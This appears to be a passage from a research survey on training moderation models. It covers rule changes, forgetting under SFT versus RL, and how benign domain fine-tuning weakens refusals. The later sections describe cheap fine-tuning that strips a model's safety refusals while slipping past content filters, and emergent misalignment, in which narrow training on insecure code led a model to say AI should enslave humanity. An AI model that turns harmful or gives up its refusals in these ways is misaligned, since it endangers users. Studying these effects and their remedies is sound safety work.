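### Separating description from judgement

Another approach is to keep the changeable rules away from the part of the system that interprets the content. In the two-model system that Ahmed and colleagues built for misleading adverts, the judge reads only the first model's descriptions and never sees the images. These are the F1 scores:

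| System | Legitimate adverts | Misleading adverts |
|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| Two models, untrained | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Two models, only the judge trained | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| Two models, both trained | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Both trained, without real misleading adverts | 78.2 | 93.6 |

Dividing the work made almost no difference until the researchers trained the judge. The last row is the most useful for a new rule. A model wrote altered descriptions of legitimate adverts, for example with a landing page that contradicted the advert's promise. These fake descriptions, which are much easier to make than fake videos, replaced real violations with little loss of accuracy.

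In principle, a rule change requires retraining only the judge, on text, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this. Their training rewards the describing model for mentioning what matters under the current rule, so if an advertiser later objected to alcohol, the descriptions might leave out a wine bottle in the background.

CaseLaw, from Lu and colleagues, replaces the judge with its library of decided cases. A model called NoteCap extracts a post's main claim, topic and style, along with the original phrases most likely to matter. Software converts this record into a list of numbers and finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and a post with no close match goes to a person.

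CaseLaw needs no training when the rules change, but the researchers trained NoteCap once, on 100,000 annotated posts. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, keeping the original phrases raised precision for safe posts from 73.0% with ordinary summaries to 85.6% with NoteCap.

The method also needs a large and varied library. Its F1 was 83.8 with 40,000 cases but 64.0 with 1,000. F1 fell to 69.5 when three quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates. A small forum's records might not be enough.

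### When a brand decides to accept alcohol

Suppose a hotel chain has kept its adverts away from content about drugs, tobacco and alcohol, and now decides to allow them beside alcohol content. GARM puts all three in one category, so raising the chain's tolerance for that category would also let in drug and tobacco content. If its vendor scores alcohol separately, the chain can raise its tolerance for alcohol alone without changing the model. Otherwise, the work required depends on how the vendor built the system.

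If the chain has 40,000 labelled posts, including 2,000 that it blocked under this category, a moderator has to look at all 2,000 again because the labels don't record which substance led to each block. At a minute each, that takes about 33 hours.

| Approach | What the chain has to redo |
|---|---|
| Policy text in the prompt, with or without special training | Edit the text |
| Yes/no questions combined by software, as in Zefr's test | Remove the question about alcohol |
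| CaseLaw | Relabel the 2,000 cases |
| Separate describing and judging models | Relabel the cases and retrain the judge |
| SFT | Relabel the cases and retrain the model, for perhaps $50 of computing |
| RL | Relabel a much smaller expert set, revise the rubric and retrain, for perhaps $300 |
| Midtraining on documents about the rules | Rewrite the documents, then repeat midtraining and all later stages |

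For one client, any of these except the last is manageable. But an agency with 100 clients, each making one such change a year, would have to retrain a model about twice a week.

Better records would avoid most of the relabelling. For PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers had models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows cannabis, and software applied the policy to those facts. If the hotel chain had stored "alcohol: yes, drugs: no" with each verdict, it could recalculate all its labels automatically. Without such records, switching from accepting alcohol to refusing it would be harder than the reverse, because the affected posts would be scattered among the 38,000 others.

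Whichever approach the chain uses, it needs to test the result. OpenAI suggests testing a revised policy on sample content before using it, to find definitions that are too broad. The sample should include both posts that show beer and posts that show cannabis, because a model that had become more lenient overall would pass a test containing only beer.

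## How much general ability does domain training cost?

When a forum trains a model on its civility rule, it changes weights the model also uses to write code, follow instructions and answer questions. The model can therefore get worse at tasks that have nothing to do with civility. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

The loss varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered models' general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points from their scores before fine-tuning. In *TARS* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to tell apart species of squirrels, birds and insects, and lost at most 2.0 points on a broad test of image understanding.

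### Gain and drop

Researchers usually test a model before and after training, both on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the trained ones, $a_{\text{new}}$ for accuracy on the new task, and $a_1$ to $a_M$ for accuracy on $M$ unrelated benchmarks. Then

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{new}}(\theta) - a_{\text{new}}(\theta_0), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[a_j(\theta_0) - a_j(\theta)\big]$$

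A small drop in general ability is weak evidence for a training method by itself, because a model that learned nothing would also show no drop. A fair comparison of two methods measures the drop each one causes for the same gain on the domain.

The measured loss also depends on the type of test. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), most of the loss came from tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice scores changed much less. A forum that tests its reply-writing model only on multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the loss.

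### RL's Razor

In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much SFT and RL make models forget. They trained a finished Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

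One study trained dozens of models with different settings, then plotted the best old-task score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. With RL, the old scores stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. With SFT, they fell, most sharply for mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

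Finding out what drives forgetting required thousands of runs, so the experiments used a small network as a toy version of the problem. The network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. It had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting was measured as the decline in that ability. Under both SFT and RL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{trained})$, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well. A simple curve fitted to it had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves much more of the variation unexplained.

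If the relationship holds, a forum could calculate the divergence on its own posts instead of testing every ability the model had before training.

### Two ways to become civil

The divergence depends on how often the trained model gives acceptable answers and on which ones it gives. Suppose the housing forum's original model has three possible replies to a post about rents: an insult, a plain civil reply ("Your chart stops in 2019") and a formal civil reply ("The data presented conclude in 2019"). Each trained version in this table is civil 99% of the time.

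| Model | Insult | Plain reply | Formal reply | KL(original‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Civil replies reweighted in proportion | 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 1.61 |
| Imitates a moderator who always writes plainly | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.83 |
| Imitates a moderator who always writes formally | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.20 |

The second row comes from

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.792} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.198} \approx 1.61$$

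in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Removing the insult contributes about 1.96 nats in all three trained versions. The rest of each figure comes from what happened to the two civil replies, and the formal moderator's style nearly doubles the total without making the model any more civil.

A reward for civility gives both civil replies the same score, so it doesn't push RL toward the rarer one. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, RL with 0/1 rewards ends at the fully correct model closest to the original, which corresponds to the proportional reweighting. Real neural networks don't satisfy those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular training run.

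SFT can also keep a model close to the original if its examples are well chosen. In the toy task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's own answers and used them as SFT data. The resulting network kept more of the old skill than the one trained with RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network also matched that network's balance between learning the new task and losing the old skill. The training answers mattered more than the algorithm, at least in the toy task.

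Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved a related result for a simple classifier. Every demonstration is correct, but the teacher prefers some wordings over others ("four" over "4", for example). Learning that preference is enough to cause errors on an earlier task, while RL from the same starting point causes none. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one class of answer than for the other. It also assumes that the model's internal representation of each prompt stays fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes it.

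### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in more language models. They trained finished Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a much larger Llama model. Each cell gives the gain and then the drop, in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

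| Trained on | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than GRPO, but everywhere else in the table it lowered general benchmark scores far more, for a similar or smaller gain on the trained task. Two of the benchmarks are safety tests, so part of each drop may come from the model refusing less often. On a separate test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, probably because the model had started to treat every prompt as a puzzle. After GRPO on the same puzzle, the win rate was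 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with the two directions of KL divergence between the trained model and an ideal model, which has the new ability and keeps its old ones. SFT minimises forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{ideal} \,\|\, \text{trained})$, which grows when the trained model neglects something that the ideal model does. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{ideal})$, which grows when the trained model does something that the ideal model wouldn't. In the experiments, RL preserved old abilities better than SFT. The textbook description suggests the opposite, because minimising forward KL should push the trained model to cover everything the ideal model does.

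A small simulation shows how this can happen. It places all possible answers along a line, with the old abilities as a hump on the left and the new task as a hump on the right. If the model is also a single hump, it can learn the new task only by moving or stretching away from the old one. SFT then forgets slightly less than RL. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new hump, SFT loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old one, while RL loses 0.70.

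If the model's probability distribution starts with two humps, RL can move the spare one to the new task and leave the other alone. SFT first stretches the spare hump, then pulls probability away from the old one, which loses 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like the two-hump case, which is plausible for a model that already answers many different kinds of request. But RL also caused forgetting when they moved the new task further from anything the model already did.

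The simulated SFT used data only from the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-hump model mathematically. If SFT trains only on new data, its loss is smallest when the old hump has no weight, and mixing in some old data can prevent this. The RL objective in that analysis includes the old behaviour in its target. So part of RL's advantage in such models comes from the difference between the two methods' training targets.

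### Where the explanations conflict

A third team, Lai, Zhao and colleagues, had reported the pattern in July 2025 in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained an image-capable Qwen model on seven tasks in turn. By the end, scores had fallen from their best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, SFT cut the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

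One weakness of the comparison is that SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than RL did. The methods also didn't always improve the model equally on the target task. On questions about pathology images, for example, SFT scored 62.2% and GRPO scored 41.3%. Another RL method, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that RL doesn't always protect general knowledge.

All three teams agree that RL can forget less than SFT even without an explicit KL penalty. The penalty can still help. Without it, Lai and colleagues had to restart unstable runs, and Chen and colleagues saw a worse trade-off when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

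The papers disagree about what protects the model from forgetting. Lai and colleagues credit selective updates. GRPO makes no change when all of a model's sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pulling the model towards the given answer. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead credit on-policy data. Both teams tried simpler forms of RL that reward correct answers without comparing them with other sampled answers, and these also caused little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that adding bad examples to offline training didn't help, so learning from mistakes isn't the explanation either.

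These results don't rule out selective updates as completely as they may seem to. Suppose every answer the model gives to a prompt is correct, and each earns a reward of 1. The average update under the simpler method is then

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. The simpler method therefore also leaves the model alone, on average, when it has nothing to learn from a prompt. That happens only because the answers come from the model itself, so "selective updates" and "on-policy data" may be two descriptions of the same effect.

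Studies disagree more substantially about the role of KL divergence. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{trained})$ and forgetting. When a small Llama model was trained on general knowledge, learning from the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence than learning from its own earlier answers (48.4 versus 39.3) but a smaller drop (28.9 versus 34.6 points). Pooling very different tasks may have weakened the correlation, since the divergences ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, but that can't explain a reversal within one task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also describes an RL model that moved further from its starting point than its SFT counterpart did, yet kept its old skills better. The divergence is a reasonable warning sign, but a forum shouldn't rely on it in place of testing the model.

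### Lower learning rates

A simpler explanation for much of the forgetting is that researchers trained SFT too aggressively. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues reran published comparisons, changing little except the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update). In one test of tool use, gentler settings lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of general ability. When they reran Chen and colleagues' worst case, the Llama model trained on general knowledge, gentler SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no drop in general ability.

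Developers usually choose the settings that score highest on the new task, which can mean a large loss of general ability for a trivial gain. On chemistry questions, choosing SFT settings by new-task accuracy alone added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 points to the drop in general ability. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the run whose gain exceeds its drop by the most, or the run with the largest gain among those whose drop stays within a fixed limit.

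The researchers started with a small batch and searched for the highest learning rate that kept the drop in general ability within two points, which took four runs instead of 21. For chemistry and tool use, this search found the same settings as the full set of runs. Testing on three benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, also led to the same choices as testing on all nine. The researchers couldn't find a warning sign of the drop in the training loss or the movement of the weights, so a developer still has to test some of the model's old abilities.

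The result weakens the claim that SFT causes forgetting because its data comes from outside the model. It applies less directly to RL's Razor, which had already varied the learning rate and compared the best models from each method. But the lowest SFT learning rate it used for the language models was $10^{-5}$, so lower rates might have improved SFT's results on those tasks.

Other evidence mostly favours smaller learning rates, though they sometimes weaken the new skill. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller rate greatly reduced the damage at comparable domain performance. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a Qwen model trained on Galician with ordinary SFT won 89.0% of comparisons with the original model but dropped 14.3 points on general tests. A smaller rate reduced the drop to 0.7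 points but also lowered the win rate to 77.5%. With LoRA, the drop was 13.4 points, so the settings still need checking when LoRA is used.

A lower learning rate does not always preserve more general ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass over the training data at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ lowered a model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%, while a rate five times smaller lowered it to 40.5%. However, this was a base model learning to write long chains of reasoning, a much bigger change than teaching a civility rule to a model that has already been post-trained. The run at the lower rate may also have ended before the model finished learning to reason this way.

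### Training on the model's own answers

RL draws new answers at every step, which takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues tested a compromise in which the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model is trained on those with ordinary SFT. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with SFT on the larger model's answers, or more accurate, and it forgot little or nothing. Collecting answers only once, before training began, wasn't enough. A forum could do the same by having its model draft replies each round and keeping those a judge or moderator accepts.

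If demonstrations have to come from another model, one similar to the model being trained may do less harm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. However, the Gemma was a finished model and the smaller Qwen was a base model, so similarity may not fully explain the difference.

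*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation, a method that combines demonstrations with on-policy data. It works like on-policy context distillation, except that the teacher, a copy of the same model, sees a demonstration for each question instead of the policy text.

In a tool-use test of self-distillation, the original model solved 42% of problems, while the teacher, which was shown the right demonstration, solved all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. Across three tasks, models trained with self-distillation learned more than those trained with SFT and lost little general ability. Running SFT first and then distilling from the original model on general prompts recovered only part of the general ability lost during SFT.

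Self-distillation also suits records that contain answers without reasoning, as many moderation records do. In a test on a reasoning version of Olmo 3, SFT on answers to medical questions, without reasoning, shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text to refer to.

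But these comparisons chose each method's settings by new-task accuracy, which Joshi and colleagues found could make SFT look worse than it has to. When they chose settings for both gain and drop, most of the difference disappeared (all figures are percentage points):

| New task | SFT: gain / drop | Self-distillation: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
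| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps a team that can run only a few trials. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the on-policy explanation more directly. On coding problems, SFT on a self-teacher's successful answers taught the model less and caused more forgetting than on-policy training from the same kind of teacher. It is unclear whether that gap would remain after the same careful tuning.

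### Replaying general material

Developers can also remind the model of what it knew by mixing general text into the training, a technique called replay. An outsider rarely has the developer's original data, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the model can supply a substitute. They gave a small finished Llama model only the marker that begins a document, and it wrote text resembling its pretraining data, such as research abstracts, stories and code. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with the combined loss

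$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{trained})$$

where the KL term covers the replayed text and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. All three are multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether replay protects a model's writing as well.

The effect of replay depends on how it is done. A KL penalty on another developer's training data worked equally well, but ordinary next-token training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay. The penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions, whereas next-token training also trains it to predict the unfamiliar text. Lai and colleagues had less success with a simpler version. Mixing in 25% of old examples reduced SFT's average drop on earlier tasks from 4.4 points to 2.8, while GRPO's drop was 0.4.

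Replay and low learning rates both limit the loss of general ability, but low learning rates make training slower. Marek and colleagues found that halving a low learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result. With replay, they could train quickly at a high rate without the usual damage. Neither remedy works fully if the model has no spare capacity. A tiny model they had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't learn Spanish without losing some of its English. Moderation companies often prefer small models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, so these models may have less room for a new skill than large ones.

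### From chemistry questions to civility rules

Almost all of these experiments used tasks with answers that software can check, such as an option letter or a tool call. None compared SFT and RL on a forum's rules or an advertiser's standard. When the rule is about civility, the reward comes from a judge that makes mistakes, and RL may move the model far from the original by rewarding outputs that exploit those mistakes.

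The argument about the formal moderator applies well to a model that writes replies, because there are many civil ways to answer a post, but much less to a classifier that returns only "yes" or "no". With only one right answer, the RL reward and the SFT label both push the model towards it, and RL can't lead to a different correct answer closer to the original model's output. RL could still have an advantage when the model reasons before its verdict, since many lines of reasoning can lead to the same verdict.

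The little evidence from moderation suggests that models lose a modest amount of general ability. Two of Alibaba's moderation models lost about three points on general tests, and gpt-oss-safeguard kept nearly all of its multilingual knowledge. But Alibaba mixed general material into its training, so a forum that fine-tunes only on its own moderation decisions may see larger losses.

Losing a general skill such as coding doesn't matter in a classifier that only labels posts, but members would notice it in an assistant that also answers their questions. A forum that needs both could train a LoRA add-on for moderation, load it only when there is a post to judge, and use the unchanged model for everything else.

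## Does domain training weaken existing safety behaviour?

Domain training can weaken a finished model's refusals as well as its general abilities. A forum that trains a model to write civil replies might end up with one that gives instructions for making a weapon, which the original model would have refused to do. The forum could easily miss the change because its members mostly ask about rents.

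### The 2023 experiments

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they spent $0.20 training a model on a small set of harmful examples. The model became more willing to help with many kinds of harmful request, including bomb-making and malware, although they had never trained it on those tasks. They concluded that the training had mostly removed existing restraints and exposed behaviour that was already there.

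They also wrote examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and only encouraged the model to do what users asked. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 of these had a similar effect, and content filters didn't flag them. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) recounts that even ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened the model's refusals. That result matters most to a forum or an advertiser, whose training data usually isn't designed to cause harm.

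### How much newer models lose

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained four small finished models on harmless data from up to five domains, with one pass of LoRA each time. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
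|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less than they did before tuning. The domain alone doesn't predict how much less, since training on code removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals but hardly any of Qwen's. Each figure comes from a single run, and results often differ across the seven tests. After medical training, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

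*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied training for customer service, which is closer to what a forum might do. It trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service. On average, the rate of clear, high-quality refusals of harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data.

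Domain models don't always become less safe, though. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found large improvements and large declines in safety, and the same model often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant. Some developers of published medical models may have added safety training, which a forum probably wouldn't do.

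General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing safety directly, because a model may score almost as well on them after fine-tuning and still have lost many of its refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages could quadruple a model's compliance with harmful requests, and that these changes in compliance were unrelated to its general ability scores.

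### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

One explanation, which Qi and colleagues put forward in 2025, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, and one that begins with "Here are the steps" will usually go on to give them. For a harmful request $x$,

$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x) = P(\text{complying start} \mid x) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x, \text{complying start})$$

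Suppose safety training has cut the first factor to 0.01 but left the second at 0.9, so the model gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. Almost every example in an ordinary dataset starts by answering the request. If training on this data raises the first factor to 0.5, the rate of harmful answers rises to 45%, even though the data contains nothing harmful.

Measurements inside models fit this account. *DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model was more inclined to comply. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also places the weakness on the output side. It found that training on 100 Alpaca examples damaged refusals much more than two other recently acquired abilities. Neither result shows that the opening words specifically are responsible.

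Another explanation concerns the weights. A model may tolerate small changes in a dangerous direction, then lose its safety behaviour quickly once it leaves a safe region. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested this by first training a copy of a model on harmful examples. The resulting change in weights gave them a danger direction, $V$. They then trained the original model on harmless data and tracked how far it moved that way:

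$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights and $\theta_t$ the weights at step $t$. When Qwen3 8B trained on Dolly, $p$ rose from 0 to about 6 while the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Moving the weights directly along the danger direction also made the model less safe, which is better evidence than the correlation alone. The sudden collapse isn't universal, however, since Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly on Alpaca.

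The direction of the weight change matters as well as its size. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), an instruction fine-tune raised a model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. Some safety can also be lost without a detectable loss on the task itself. This happened when only a quarter of the fine-tune's change was applied, which still raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 4 points.

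Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that harmless data can make a model less safe because some harmless examples teach the same change as harmful ones, from refusing to answering. They reworded harmless requests so that a model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers as training targets. An automatic judge scored the tuned models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 after training on the ordinary requests, 2.82 after the reworded ones and 4.64 after openly harmful data.

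The researchers also made four versions of the same 100 examples, keeping the answers identical. The untrained model refused 6% of the requests in the mildest version and 88% in the most alarming one. After training, the harm score rose steadily across the versions, from 1.07 to 2.03. The researchers ran this test only once, but it supports their explanation better than their comparison of weight updates does. In the weights where the reworded and ordinary data differed most, the reworded data's updates had similarities of 0.13 and 0.23 to those from two harmful datasets, only slightly above the ordinary data's 0.04 and 0.20.

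It is still unclear how much training on ordinary data weakens safety behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues found almost no damage after training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Yet in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a Llama 3 model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 Alpaca examples. That experiment updated all the weights, and the two studies also measured harm differently.

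### When narrow training spreads

The experiments so far concern a model that stops refusing. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, with no other instruction. The model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity.

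When the training data presented the same insecure code as educational, training had little effect on the model's other behaviour. The model still learned to write the same flaws, so the code alone can't explain why its behaviour changed without that framing. A plausible explanation is that insecure code with no stated reason trains the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, while the same code is helpful when a teacher asks for it.

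Misaligned answers can be rare even after training on insecure code. In Dickson's later test of nine open models, this training raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.68%, or about one answer in 150. Training on other subjects has larger effects, and bad medical advice is among the worst.

Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice increased the models' self-interest and their willingness to comply with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. Llama 3.1 8B changed steadily as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5 9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until the share reached 90%, but testing the same trained model with reasoning switched off showed that it had also changed steadily. An operator who tests a model with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could therefore release a model that behaves less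 safely than it did in testing.

### Training on insults and hate speech

Moderation datasets contain many insults by design. There seems to be no direct test of how training on insults affects a model's wider safety behaviour, so the answer has to come from related experiments. The effect depends largely on whether the model learns to label the insults or to write them.

Training a model to label insults doesn't directly train it to write them, as long as only the label counts as a training target. If the post counts too, the model also learns to write the post. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that training on short labels does less damage to safety. A Llama 2 model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests after learning to classify film reviews, compared with 46.4% after training on code and 66.0% after mathematics.

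Film reviews are much milder than hate speech, though. A cautious model may refuse to process a hateful post, and moderation training teaches it to respond, which resembles the change from refusing to answering that Wang, Hu and colleagues studied. One of their results suggests that the change might stay within the moderation task. The tuned model failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests when they added alarming words as a block at the end of each request, but 69% when they scattered the same words through the text. They think the model could learn to ignore words in a predictable place without becoming more compliant in general. A fixed moderation prompt might offer a similar shortcut. It may not be complete protection, since the moderation model gpt-oss-safeguard lost some of its safety as a chatbot.

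The risk is greater when the model learns to imitate answers that contain insults. If a forum trained a reply-writing model on its old threads, the training data would include replies like "Only an idiot would trust these figures" unless someone removed them. This case is closer to the insecure code experiment because the model learns to mistreat the person it is answering.

Some operators need a model to write violations as test cases for a classifier. The educational version of the code experiment suggests that each training request should state that purpose. Doing so might keep the behaviour from spreading, but the model would still learn to write convincing insults for anyone who gave the same reason.

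### Remedies and their costs

Replacing SFT with RL isn't enough to preserve a model's safety behaviour, even though RL often causes less forgetting. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that RL can also remove this behaviour.

A more direct remedy is to mix safety examples into the domain data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Alssum and colleagues compared this with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Dark experience replay (DER) stores each safety prompt $x$ with the original model's raw scores $z$ for the possible next tokens. It then penalises the trained model's scores $f_\theta(x)$ for moving away from them:

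$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal representation of the domain data close to the original.

With harmless mathematics data, DER cut the rate of unsafe answers from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of mathematics problems the model solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. The researchers then made the test harder by replacing 10% of the training data with harmful examples:

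| Method | Unsafe answers | Maths problems solved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 5.8% | 21.4% | Not reported |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

The last column covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. DER's 14.4% could be a nuisance on a housing forum, where people ask how to kill mould. LwF looks better on these requests, but when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 55.6%, against 3.5% for DER. DER also needs few safety examples. Using 50 instead of 250 raised its rate of unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

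These were older models, and the researchers had done the safety training themselves, using 10,000 examples. That may be why training on mathematics weakened safety so much more here than in the experiments by Seth and colleagues, who started from models that their developers had fully post-trained. A newer, fully post-trained model may gain less from either method.

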